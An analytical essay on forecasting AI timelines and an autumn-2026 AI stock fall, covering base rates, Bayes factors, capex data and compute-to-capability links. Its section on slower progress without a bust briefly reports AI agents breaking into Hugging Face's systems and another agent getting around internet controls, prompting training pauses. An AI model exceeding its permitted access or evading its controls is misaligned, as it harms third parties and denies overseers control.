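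The estimate depends mostly on p. Davidson considered several reference classes, including 11 ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields had set out to build, which took a median of 75 years. He prefers a p between 1/1,000 and 1/100, but calls all his arguments for this range fairly weak. The forecaster must also choose how quickly failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) shows that 100 failures lower an initial chance of 1/100 to 1/200 in the simple version, but only to 1/110 if the forecaster starts out ten times as sure of it.

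A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method useless because AI research never had a clear "first trial" with a sensible probability of success. The objection is fair to the extent that nobody can measure that probability. But Davidson also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades its annual probabilities were within a factor of two of those from his original method.

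Davidson's final estimate is a weighted average. Counting trials in calendar years, researchers' work or computing power gives a 4%, 8% or 15% chance of AGI by 2036, respectively. If each gets a weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% goes to the possibility that AGI can't be built, the average is 8.1%, close to his published 8%. He set the starting weights by intuition, then adjusted them according to how well each version had predicted the absence of AGI so far.

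Forecasters estimating the chance of a crash can adjust their weights in the same way. Suppose an event occurs that had a 30% chance if AI resembles past booms and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The weight on the analogy in the earlier example then falls from 0.6 to 0.43, and the probability of a crash falls from 38% to 33%.

The method fails to account for how close the goal is. Davidson thought in 2021 that its near-term probabilities were too high, because the AI of the time was nowhere near AGI. They may now be too low. If 2026 ends without AGI, the annual probability will have fallen from 1/364 to 1/370 over six years, even though AI models have become far more capable in that time. Davidson meant his figures as a starting point, to be adjusted using evidence about how close AGI is.

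### Does starting from base rates help?

The best evidence on people comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. The Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams, taught some of its forecasters to look for comparison classes, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that this course in reasoning about probability took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6–11% over a control group across four years. They did not determine which parts of the course were responsible, so the benefit of base rates alone is unknown.

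Experiments on AI forecasters can test the parts of a forecasting method separately, because researchers can change a single instruction. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four language models 100 questions about events in late 2024 and compared 37 instructions with a plain request for a probability. A second experiment tested longer instructions and added two models. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The models averaged about 0.21, while always answering 50% would score 0.25.

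| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Give odds conditional on two or three related statements (second experiment) | +0.023 |

The gains from base rates are small, and in the researchers' main analysis they could be due to chance. The harm from the Bayesian instruction is more certain. That instruction also produced the most extreme forecasts, on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. Multiplying overlapping pieces of evidence as if they were independent would make forecasts more extreme, but the experiment doesn't show that this was the cause.

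These models are now two years old, and newer ones may handle the arithmetic better. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on prediction-market questions from this spring. All 12 forecast better when they could search dated news and run calculations, and the gains were largest when more new evidence had appeared. The best model still did worse than the market, scoring 0.546 against 0.498 on a multi-outcome version of the Brier score, where lower is better. The study did not test base rates separately.

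The evidence therefore favours starting from a base rate, though not strongly. All of it comes from questions that closed within months or a few years, and nobody has shown that starting from a base rate improves forecasts of a decade-long technology boom. The case for mechanically multiplying Bayes factors is even weaker.

### How much proof does a surprising claim need?

The dispute over novelty is mostly about which prior probability to start from and how strong the later evidence has to be to overcome it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky suggests that the feeling that a claim is "too wild" to believe usually rests on some simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim very unlikely. This simple view provides the prior. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain what sets the company apart from all the start-ups that didn't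 succeed.

Karnofsky applies this to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a fundamentally different world. He uses Davidson's figures for AGI as the prior. The last column below gives the Bayes factor that the more specific evidence about AI would need in order to justify Karnofsky's probabilities.

| Arrival by | Davidson's estimate | Karnofsky's estimate | Bayes factor needed |
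| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2036 | 8% | Just over 10% | About 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | About 67% | 8 |

Karnofsky concludes that the burden of proof is not enormous, and he is clearly right about 2036. Raising the odds by a factor of 8 requires more evidence, roughly three independent findings that each double them. Karnofsky also discloses that he was co-head of the organisation that published Davidson's prior, so that prior isn't neutral.

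His larger claim, that this century has a 15–30% chance of being the most important in history, needs much stronger evidence. He argues that the prior should be about 1 in 1,000, because humanity is probably still near its beginning and technology has advanced unusually fast in recent centuries. Raising that to even 15% requires a Bayes factor of about 180.

Karnofsky objects to the rule of rejecting all claims that sound wild or lack expert consensus. If some people do live in the most important century, this rule would reliably lead them to the wrong conclusion. This is a good argument against a rule that no realistic evidence could overcome, but not against a low prior, which is expected to be wrong in the rare case and right in the others.

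AgentMa (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *But AI is Different*, arguing that people in debates about AI risk answer any comparison with history by imagining a future system so powerful that the comparison no longer applies. If someone points out that physical shortages of computing power limit how fast AI can improve itself, they reply that a more intelligent system would find a way around them. The system doesn't exist yet, so no observation can count against the claim. AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts give probabilities of disaster as far apart as 1% and 50%.

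If a claim fits every possible observation equally well, no observation can raise its odds. So "AI is different" changes the forecast only if it predicts something that rival claims do not. Parts of it now make such predictions. When AgentMa wrote in May that current systems showed no recursive self-improvement, few outsiders could have checked. METR later did, in its assessment of Anthropic, and found that AI had sped up the company's progress. That finding is disputed, but it is evidence because METR could have found no acceleration.

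In a comment on the post, Vivek S argues that history is a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether it will automate all intellectual work. Electricity and television never did, and Vivek S thinks AI has a much clearer way of doing so. Vivek S is therefore not just noting that AI is new, but identifying a difference that could change the outcome.

*Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* argues that when an event lies outside past experience, experts tend to keep assuming that "things continue roughly as they were" until they have proof, by which time it is too late. Zucker grants that this assumption is usually a reasonable forecast and that most predicted catastrophes never arrive. On 31 January 2020, the news site Vox asked on Twitter whether the new coronavirus would be a deadly pandemic, and answered "No." A week later, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper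 listed how much was still unknown and warned that deaths could reach tens of thousands. The figure she gave was also far too low, but her warning gave readers a reason to prepare.

Covid is a weaker example than it looks, because pandemics had precedents in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. People who compared the virus with ordinary flu used a bad reference class, and with a better one they would have seen the danger. A fair test of the "nothing happens" default would also count alarms that came to little, such as the 2003 SARS outbreak, which killed fewer than 1,000 people. Zucker's argument works against anyone who rounds a small probability down to zero. If "nothing happens" is right 97% of the time, the forecast probability that something happens should be 3%. His example of an asteroid with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth shows why the difference matters, since nobody would wait for certainty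 before preparing.

These arguments suggest treating a new feature differently depending on whether it predicts something that people can check. If it does, the forecaster can give it a Bayes factor and let it move the odds as far as the evidence justifies. Otherwise, the feature is a reason to trust the analogy less, and the forecaster can reduce the analogy's weight in the mixture. If the analogy implies a 50% chance of a crash and still gets 60% of the weight, the combined probability can't fall below 30%, however different AI may turn out to be.

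### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some forecasters think nobody should give a single probability for questions like these. They argue that intuitions about probability are only as good as the feedback that formed them, and nobody has had feedback on the arrival of AGI, only on related questions such as next year's test scores. An honest forecast, in their view, is a range, such as 10–40%, which should widen gradually as the event becomes less precedented. A range is still a forecast, because someone who says 10–40% thinks the event is less likely than not.

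Critics answer that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual questions. That record shows only how precise people can be in those fields, and it's unclear how much of that precision carries over to others. The ends of a range are also as debatable as any single number, and a forecaster who always says 5–95% will never be clearly wrong.

The same arithmetic works for ranges. In the earlier example, reasonable weights on the reference classes gave a 19–40% chance that AI investment falls. If a new feature has a Bayes factor between 0.5 and 1, combining the two lowest values gives about 10%, and combining the two highest gives 40%.

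Decision-makers can't always wait for the range to narrow. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings before the fatal launch in 1986. Risk managers routinely use rough and disputed probabilities, and they must when doing nothing is one of the options.

The whole range often supports the same decision. Suppose a maker of cooling equipment would lose $20 million if investment in data centres fell, and could insure against this loss for $1 million. Insurance is worth buying if the probability of a fall is above 5%. The entire 10–40% range is above that, so the company doesn't need to choose a single probability.

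If the insurance costs $6 million, the threshold is 30%, which is within the range. The table shows the average cost to the company at each end of the range, including the price of any insurance.

| Choice | If the probability is 10% | If it is 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No insurance | $2m | $8m |
| Full insurance | $6m | $6m |
| Insurance for a third of the loss | $3.3m | $7.3m |

A manager who wants the best result in the worst case would buy full insurance, since $6 million is less than $8 million. A manager who wants to limit regret, the gap between the chosen option and the one that would have been best had the probability been known, would prefer no insurance to full insurance, because its largest regret is $2 million rather than $4 million. Insuring a third of the loss is better by that standard, with a regret of $1.3 million at either end of the probability range. The choice between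 these rules depends on how well the company could survive a bad outcome, which a forecast cannot determine.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for plausible, serious scenarios without waiting for agreement on their probability, as military planners do. They also want planners to decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Their suggested triggers include AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. The equipment maker could similarly buy partial insurance now and agree to buy the rest if its largest customers start delaying orders. That only works if insurers will still sell it at an affordable price once the delays begin.

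## How investment and capability affect each other

Money affects AI progress slowly. Share prices can halve in weeks, but companies take months or years to reduce construction, and longer still to fall behind in training new models. An equipment maker that waits for its customers to delay orders may therefore get the early warning it is counting on. Progress also supports share prices, because better models earn revenue. By early December 2026, AI shares had fallen a long way and weaker borrowers were struggling to raise money, but the largest companies had not cut their spending plans.

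### From share prices to AI models and back

| Link | Rough delay | Reason for the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share prices to cost of capital | Days to weeks | Investors reprice new shares and bonds almost at once |
| Cost of capital to capex | Six months to two years | Companies have signed contracts and still have cash |
| Capex to computing power | Months to several years | Chips go in quickly, but only where there is a building with electricity |
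| Computing power to capability | Six months to a year | Experiments, training and testing take time |
| Capability to revenue | Weeks to months | Customers can try a new model the day it appears |
| Revenue to share prices | Days | Investors react to each report |

These delays are estimates. The second is based on earlier booms, in which railway investment in Britain kept rising for two years after share prices peaked, and telecoms investment in America for about one. The third varies most. A grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's, cited in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). If the slowest connections are excluded, a fall in share prices would take one to four years to affect what AI models can do.

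The cost of capital, which is the return that investors and lenders demand for their money, matters less for chips than it did for railways. The yearly cost of owning an asset is roughly its loss of value plus the return on the money tied up in it. A chip that lasts six years loses 17% of its price a year, so at a required return of 10% it costs 27% of its price a year to own. If the required return rises to 13%, the yearly cost rises to 30%, about a tenth more. For a railway line that lasts 40 years, the same change raises the yearly cost from 12.5% to 15.5%, about a quarter more.

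In late November, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%, according to CNA (2026). At a rate that high, a chip costs 35% of its purchase price a year, and few customers would pay enough rent to cover that.

A faster feedback loop involves only finance. Much of the expected demand for computing power comes from a few AI laboratories, whose contracts support their suppliers' share prices. OpenAI has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Spread evenly over four years, that is nearly $190 billion a year. OpenAI's annual revenue run rate is $50 billion, and it reportedly aims for just over $100 billion in 2027 (dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026)). OpenAI therefore depends on new investors, and if they hold back, its suppliers' shares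 can fall before the lack of funding affects the quality of AI models.

### The fall of autumn 2026

Nvidia and the Nasdaq reached record highs on 6 October. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) gives their losses up to 20 November, and CNA covers the other shares up to 25 November.

| Index or company | Fall | From |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | 11.6% | 6 October |
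| Nasdaq Composite | 17.9% | 6 October |
| Nasdaq-100 | 20%, briefly | 6 October |
| Alphabet | About 35% | Midyear |
| Broadcom | 41% | Its 2026 high |
| Philadelphia chip index | 43% | June |
| Nvidia | 47.5% | 6 October |

Chip shares had fallen by at least 40%, the usual threshold for a crash, but the wider market had not come close to that. A forecast of "a crash in AI shares" that didn't name an index could therefore be judged right or wrong.

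Stocks soon recovered part of the loss. By 1 December Nvidia was about 34% below its record (The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026)) and the S&P 500 was only 5.3% below its own (Head Topics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*). On 4 December Nvidia fell another 7.8% and the S&P 500 another 1.5%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That left the S&P 500 nearly 7% below its record.

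Journalists have offered at least four causes:

- **Debt.** In mid-October a chart of CoreWeave's rising bond yields spread on social media, and the slump in its shares and bonds set off a worldwide fall in AI stocks (Investing News Network (2026)). At the end of the month, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion of market value after their results showed how much cash the building was using up.
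- **Borrowing costs.** The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2026 for the first time since 2023. By early December the American government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years, and traders expected another rise within days.
- **Votes against data centres.** In the midterm elections of 3 November, voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to restrict building. Two days later the Nasdaq fell by about 5% in midday trading.
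- **Nvidia's own troubles.** Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair and soon returned. Reuters reported that regulators were examining the company's accounts, and in December Nvidia was expected to miss a filing deadline.

Explanations of this kind are easy to find afterwards. Technology shares rose on the day after the election, for example, so the vote can't have been an obvious disaster for them. Alphabet's 13% fall in one session had a second explanation, which was that growth in its search revenue had slowed from 17% to 12% in a quarter (Business Standard's *AI capex boom*, 2026).

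The cost of insuring against default reached records at Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave. A scandal at Nvidia doesn't explain that, so lenders were evidently worried about debt as well.

### Which links have moved

The first link is from share prices to the cost of capital, and lower share prices have clearly made capital more expensive. With its share price 35% lower, Alphabet has to sell 54% more shares to raise the same sum. OpenAI cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation. CoreWeave said it would not sell ordinary bonds at current prices and would borrow against its customers' contracts instead. Rising interest rates would have made capital more expensive anyway, so the fall in share prices accounts for only part of the increase.

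The second link, the effect of the cost of capital on capex, has hardly shown up at the large companies. Amazon said in October that it expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expected a significant increase. SpaceX planned to raise its spending from $88 billion to $278 billion, according to Finance.ua. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald reports that it did so because other companies delivered capacity late.

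Most of these plans predate the election and the worst of the fall. The companies usually update their forecasts in late January, so the absence of cuts in November is only weak evidence that the plans have held. Later evidence is thinner but points the same way. Nvidia raised its revenue outlook in November, and on 1 December Amazon sought to borrow $13 billion through notes convertible into shares. Moody's said on 30 November that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave could spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, up from about $800 billion in 2026.

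That would be growth of about 25%, after the largest companies' quarterly spending rose by 84% in a year. Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* (2026) reports that Moody's expects slower growth partly because investors are paying more attention to returns. Moody's analysts also warn that higher financing costs could eventually slow spending, especially at companies with little room to borrow.

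Existing contracts make quick cuts difficult. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases that had not yet begun. Such commitments keep construction going when share prices fall, but leave a company with fewer options if revenue is lower than expected.

Investors seem to doubt the plans more than analysts do. Mint (2026) reports that Nvidia's share price fell from 25 times its expected earnings at the start of the year to 9.8 times by the end of November. If 25 was a fair multiple, the new price implies earnings about 60% below forecast. Higher interest rates and the scandal probably explain some of the gap, since the rival chip designer AMD still traded at 25 times expected earnings. But AMD's multiple had been 44 two months earlier, and it fell because the company's share price dropped 31% while analysts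 raised their earnings forecasts by 23%.

One reason for doubt is that companies may be building too many data centres. Andy DeVries of the research firm CreditSights estimates from utilities' announcements that operators have committed to 171 gigawatts of new capacity, while the average forecast of extra demand by 2030 is 83 gigawatts. The two figures may not cover the same years, and companies often cancel projects, so the surplus could be much smaller than it looks.

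It is too early to see any effect of the fall on computing power or capability. Revenue has been mixed, for reasons that have little to do with share prices. OpenAI's sales jumped after it released GPT-6 in September, then stalled after the weaker reception of GPT-6.2, according to unnamed people cited by the *Wall Street Journal*. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*). If the account is right, changes in capability affect revenue within two months. Anthropic's shares fell below their issue price of $83 in November but were 45% above it by 3 December, so investors were not treating the two laboratories alike.

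Better technology doesn't always raise share prices. AI shares fell in July when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheaper model.

### What slower growth in computing power would do

A fall in investment is more likely to slow the growth of companies' computing power than to reverse it. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put capital spending at the five largest American spenders at about $1.7 trillion for 2022 to 2026, including a forecast for 2026, and estimate another $1.09 trillion for 2027. That would increase the cumulative total by 65% in 2027. If the companies spent 20% less in 2027 than in 2026, the total would still grow by 36%. This calculation ignores equipment that wears out.

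Progress depends on both the computing power used in training and how efficiently researchers use it. Multiplying the two gives effective compute. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If growth in training compute drops to 1.5-fold and efficiency still grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 4.5-fold. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so progress would continue at log 4.5 / log 15, or a little over 55%, of its former speed.

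This is probably too optimistic, because researchers find more efficient methods largely by running experiments, which also need chips. The table shows how much this matters. Its last column is based on the assumption that METR's time horizon now doubles every 131 days and that this growth slows in proportion.

| What drives efficiency | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Speed of progress | Horizon doubles every |
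| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Something other than compute | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 55% | 8 months |
| Compute and staff | 1.8-fold | 2.7-fold | 36% | 12 months |
| Experimental compute only | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 25% | 17 months |

The last two rows apply the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) to the same drop in compute growth. In the main version, efficiency depends only on experimental compute. Since time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. In another version, researchers' labour counts for two-thirds of the input to efficiency and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%.

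Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same methods but different amounts of compute, so any difference in time horizon should come from compute. Models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long, and a single slope fitted both families well. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, which would make a slowdown in compute growth delay capability progress more.

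They then used OpenAI's own projections from 2025, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. A model with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% chance, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

The dates are already outdated because time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month doubling time they assume, and OpenAI has changed its plans. The proportional relationship is more useful, though the evidence for it is limited. For instance, the researchers estimate that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

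Their model also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods ever faster without needing more chips. That assumption is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI's help with research, not faster growth in training compute, explained most of Anthropic's acceleration. The two would be consistent if Anthropic ran many more experiments, which it may have done. But if AI can replace experiments as well as researchers, a shortage of money would slow progress much less than the table suggests.

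Companies could also protect training by using fewer chips for other work. Meta, for example, expects to make its Muse assistant more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which could free chips for research if demand for the assistant grows more slowly than its efficiency. So a spending cut might do little damage to capability in its first year.

### What spending reveals about expected productivity

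Some economists treat investment as evidence about capability. Wachter and Wachter ask what level of AI productivity managers must expect for their spending to make sense. They assume that companies keep building until one more data centre would earn no extra profit. Under that assumption, if AI becomes twice as productive, companies want twice as much AI capital.

The calculation starts with the five companies' spending of $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year and that sum just replaced it, they owned $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027, they are on course to spend $2,452 billion. Some of this expands the stock and the rest replaces what wears out. If I is the total spending, K the original stock and δ the share that wears out each year, the expected rise in productivity is

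(I/K + 1 − δ) / (1 + 3δ) = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7-fold.

The formula puts the whole expansion in 2024, although most of the spending comes later. Moving the expansion to the end of the period raises the answer to between 3.4 and 5. But the answer could also be too high, because companies may be building partly for improvements they consider possible but not certain.

Wachter and Wachter then estimate AI's effect on GDP. They assume a 50% chance of a further jump of the same size in each of 2028 and 2029. GDP ends up about 5% higher with no further jump, 20% higher with one, and 58% higher with two. They chose the 50% to represent complete uncertainty rather than deriving it from the companies' spending, so the wide range of outcomes partly reflects that choice.

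Even the 2.7 measures only what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers would spend the same amount if they shared a mistaken belief, as in the fibre-optic boom. American telecoms investment had doubled by 2000, shortly before the bust. Someone who assumed the increase was permanent would have concluded, by the same reasoning, that the industry expected its productivity to double. Wachter and Wachter therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the true gain if managers are too optimistic.

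Companies may also invest for defensive reasons. Lu Zhang, a venture capitalist, told Investing News Network that large technology companies have to invest because they can't risk letting a competitor control computing power. For Google, a data centre that prevents losses in its search business can be worth building even if AI adds nothing to the company's total profit. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* accepts that the spending reveals what AI companies believe, but notes that the estimate requires many assumptions, including some about market power.

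High spending is weak evidence that AI will become much more productive. Managers know things that outsiders don't, such as their customers' orders, so their spending has a Bayes factor above 1. But investors were also confident in the booms that failed, so the factor can't be very large. A forecaster who expects capability to rise because companies are spending, and spending to rise because capability will, counts the same belief twice.

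An investment boom might have lasting effects even if investors were too optimistic. Caballero (2026) models an economy in which high valuations lead companies to install a lot of AI capital. That capital shifts income towards wealthy owners who save much of it, which eventually lowers interest rates. If companies install enough before investors correct their mistake, the economy can sustain the larger stock of capital even after valuations fall. The timing would have to be good, because today's chips will need replacing within about six years.

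### Slower progress without a bust

AI progress can also slow while money is plentiful. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks in August. The pause came after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after another agent got around its internet controls, and it later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

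Neither company was short of money. The influence ran in the other direction in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, other industry leaders agreed, and AI and chip shares fell around the world. Chip shares recovered within about a week.

Short pauses delay progress only slightly. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, a complete two-week halt leaves it about 7% shorter than it would have been. A year in which training compute grew only 1.5-fold would set progress back by more than five months, even if efficiency were unaffected. A pause also leaves the chips in place, so researchers may be able to make up some of the lost time. Repeated or industry-wide pauses would matter more, and they wouldn't show up in a company's capex.

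Political opposition could have a longer effect. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, reports that after the election the technology analyst Dan Ives expected that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned American AI data centres would never go ahead, and that up to another 20% might face long regulatory delays. He still expected spending to pass $1 trillion in 2027, but thought its growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. A senior executive at Meta said every large cloud company was considering building abroad. Doing so could preserve much of the computing power, but new American export rules complicate it. Banks paused a large loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia days after the United States began to require licences for such shipments.

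Shortages can also raise prices, so that spending keeps growing quickly while growth in the equipment it buys slows. According to Moody's, customers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028. Earlier this year, Meta raised its spending forecast and attributed the increase to higher component prices (International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026)). If prices rose by 20% in a year, 25% more spending would buy only about 4% more equipment. A forecaster judging how investment will affect capability therefore needs to count the chips and gigawatts that companies bring into use as well as the dollars they spend.

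## A worked forecast of AI investment and capability to the end of 2028

Based on the judgements below, there is a 35% chance that the four largest AI spenders invest less in 2027 or 2028 than in the year before, and a 34% chance that AI capability grows clearly more slowly than its recent trend. The most likely combination is higher spending in 2028 than in 2026 and progress on trend, with a probability of one in three. The evidence runs to 4 December 2026. Many of the inputs are judgements that illustrate the method, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate.

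### Outcomes that someone can check

The investment outcome is the change in the combined capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta from 2026 to 2028, adjusted for American inflation. "Roughly level" means within 10% of the 2026 figure. The four companies were on course to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If inflation runs at 3% a year, "lower" means less than about $700 billion in 2028 and "higher" means more than about $850 billion.

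The forecaster has to name the companies because published totals cover different groups. Moody's counts six American companies, whose capital spending could rise from over $800 billion in 2026 to over $1 trillion in 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports the research firm TrendForce's forecast of $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 for nine companies, four of them Chinese. Combining Moody's 2026 figure with TrendForce's 2027 figure would give growth of almost 90%, when Moody's expects about 25% and TrendForce 60%.

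The forecast also needs a rule for leases, because a company that rents a data centre instead of building one can reduce its capex without giving up any computing power. According to Key4biz, Moody's found that the five largest cloud companies had signed about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun. The simplest rule is to count only purchases of property and equipment, by calendar quarter, in both years.

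The forecast measures capability progress by how much the best score of any publicly available model on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rises between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, it would rise 28 points. A rise of 21 to 35 points counts as on trend, a smaller one as slower and a larger one as faster. Because only public models count, a company that withholds its best model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, would make progress look slower than it is.

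The index might stop working if models passed nearly every test in it. In that case, the forecaster would use METR's 80% time horizon instead, counting five index points as roughly one doubling. Fewer than 4.2 doublings in the two years would count as slower, and more than 7 as faster. METR would need much longer tasks to measure growth on that scale. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos in May. Another two years on trend would multiply that by almost 50, to about 150 hours, and few of METR's present tasks take a person more than eight hours. If neither measure works in 2028, the forecaster should declare the question void.

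### Similar questions with different answers

"Will AI shares crash?" was already an ambiguous question in November because it didn't specify a starting date and price. The Philadelphia chip index closed at 8,708 on the 25th, according to AskTraders' *Qualcomm Gains as Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Recovers Most of Drop*. That was 43% below its June peak, which counts as a crash, but only 24% below its close on 29 October. A new crash measured from 8,708 would require a fall to about 5,200. The index had also risen 14% on the Monday of that week and fallen almost 8% on the Tuesday, so changing the starting date by a day could change whether a forecast was right.

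None of this settles whether companies will spend less, and some evidence that seems relevant doesn't show whether total spending will fall. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a capex cut within six months (PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*). That figure is a share of managers, not the probability of a cut, and total spending can rise even if one company cuts. The research firm SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2028 by about 28%, as reported in International Business Times' *Chip Stocks Bleed as Nvidia Crisis Drags Nasdaq Lower*, but spending 28% below the earlier forecast could still be far above its 2026 level.

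AI spending could fall sharply in 2028 without ending up lower than in 2026. Suppose real spending grows by a quarter in 2027. A drop of up to 12% in 2028 would still count as "higher" than 2026 in this forecast, and only a drop of more than 28% would count as "lower". American telecoms companies cut their spending by an average of 21% a year after 2000. If AI companies did the same in 2028, spending would return almost exactly to its 2026 level. That would count as "roughly level" here, though it could accurately be reported as a collapse in AI investment.

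### From the base rate to a 35% chance of a fall

The base rate comes from infrastructure booms. In an earlier illustration, investment falls in 80% of cases after the shares crash and in 15% otherwise. The shares that crashed in those booms mostly belonged to the companies building the infrastructure. This time chipmakers' shares have fallen the most, whereas Alphabet, the hardest hit of the four builders for which a figure is available, was down about 35% in late November. If the builders' shares have a 50% chance of crashing, investment has a 47.5% chance of falling.

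That figure covers a fall in spending at any time. If AI spending lagged share prices by as long as railway investment did, it would peak in 2028 and fall in 2029, too late for this forecast, but telecoms spending peaked sooner after share prices did. Lowering the 80% to 70% allows for a late fall and reduces the estimate to 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 15% = 42.5%.

Two new features then change the odds:

- **Paying customers.** AI companies' revenue has grown at a record pace. Grace Peters of J.P. Morgan Private Bank writes in the newspaper *Al Bayan* that the largest cloud companies' order backlogs grew by more than 140% in a year. When PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, none planned to cut their AI budget. All of this reflects the same demand, so it gets a single Bayes factor, 0.75. A lower one would be hard to defend, because part of the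 backlog comes from AI laboratories that need new funding to pay their bills, and the executives answered before the fall in share prices.
- **Equipment that companies buy in batches.** A company can skip a generation of chips and still use the ones it has, whereas half a railway line earns nothing. This makes a quick fall easier. Companies also have to replace worn-out chips, which puts a floor under spending, so the factor is only 1.2.

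The need to borrow gets no separate factor because the base rate already includes it. Moody's calculates that its six companies generated $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June, well short of what they will spend in 2026. That is a real weakness, but railway, telecoms and shale companies also depended on outside money.

AI's role in its own development has no precedent, so the forecaster accounts for it by giving the railway analogy a weight of 0.75. If the analogy fails, the forecaster puts the chance of a fall in investment at 20%. AI that does useful research might then make computing power so valuable that companies never cut back, but a very cheap model or a strict law could end construction for reasons that no railway company faced.

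| Step | Probability of an investment fall |
| --- | --- |
| Infrastructure booms, no deadline | 47.5% |
| Deadline at the end of 2028 | 42.5% |
| Paying customers (odds × 0.75) | 36% |
| Equipment bought in batches (odds × 1.2) | 40% |
| A quarter of the weight on the analogy failing | 35% |

Extending the trend in capex would give a much more optimistic forecast. International Business Times notes that the four companies' spending has roughly tripled in two years, and another tripling would bring it to about $2.2 trillion in 2028. But in earlier booms spending also rose steeply until the year it began to fall, so a rising trend is little help in predicting when a fall will come. Growth already shows signs of slowing. Peters reports that three of the largest cloud companies spent less in the third quarter than analysts expected, and that analysts are raising their forecasts by the smallest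 amounts since late 2023. She still expects the companies to have cash left over again in 2028.

### How capability would respond

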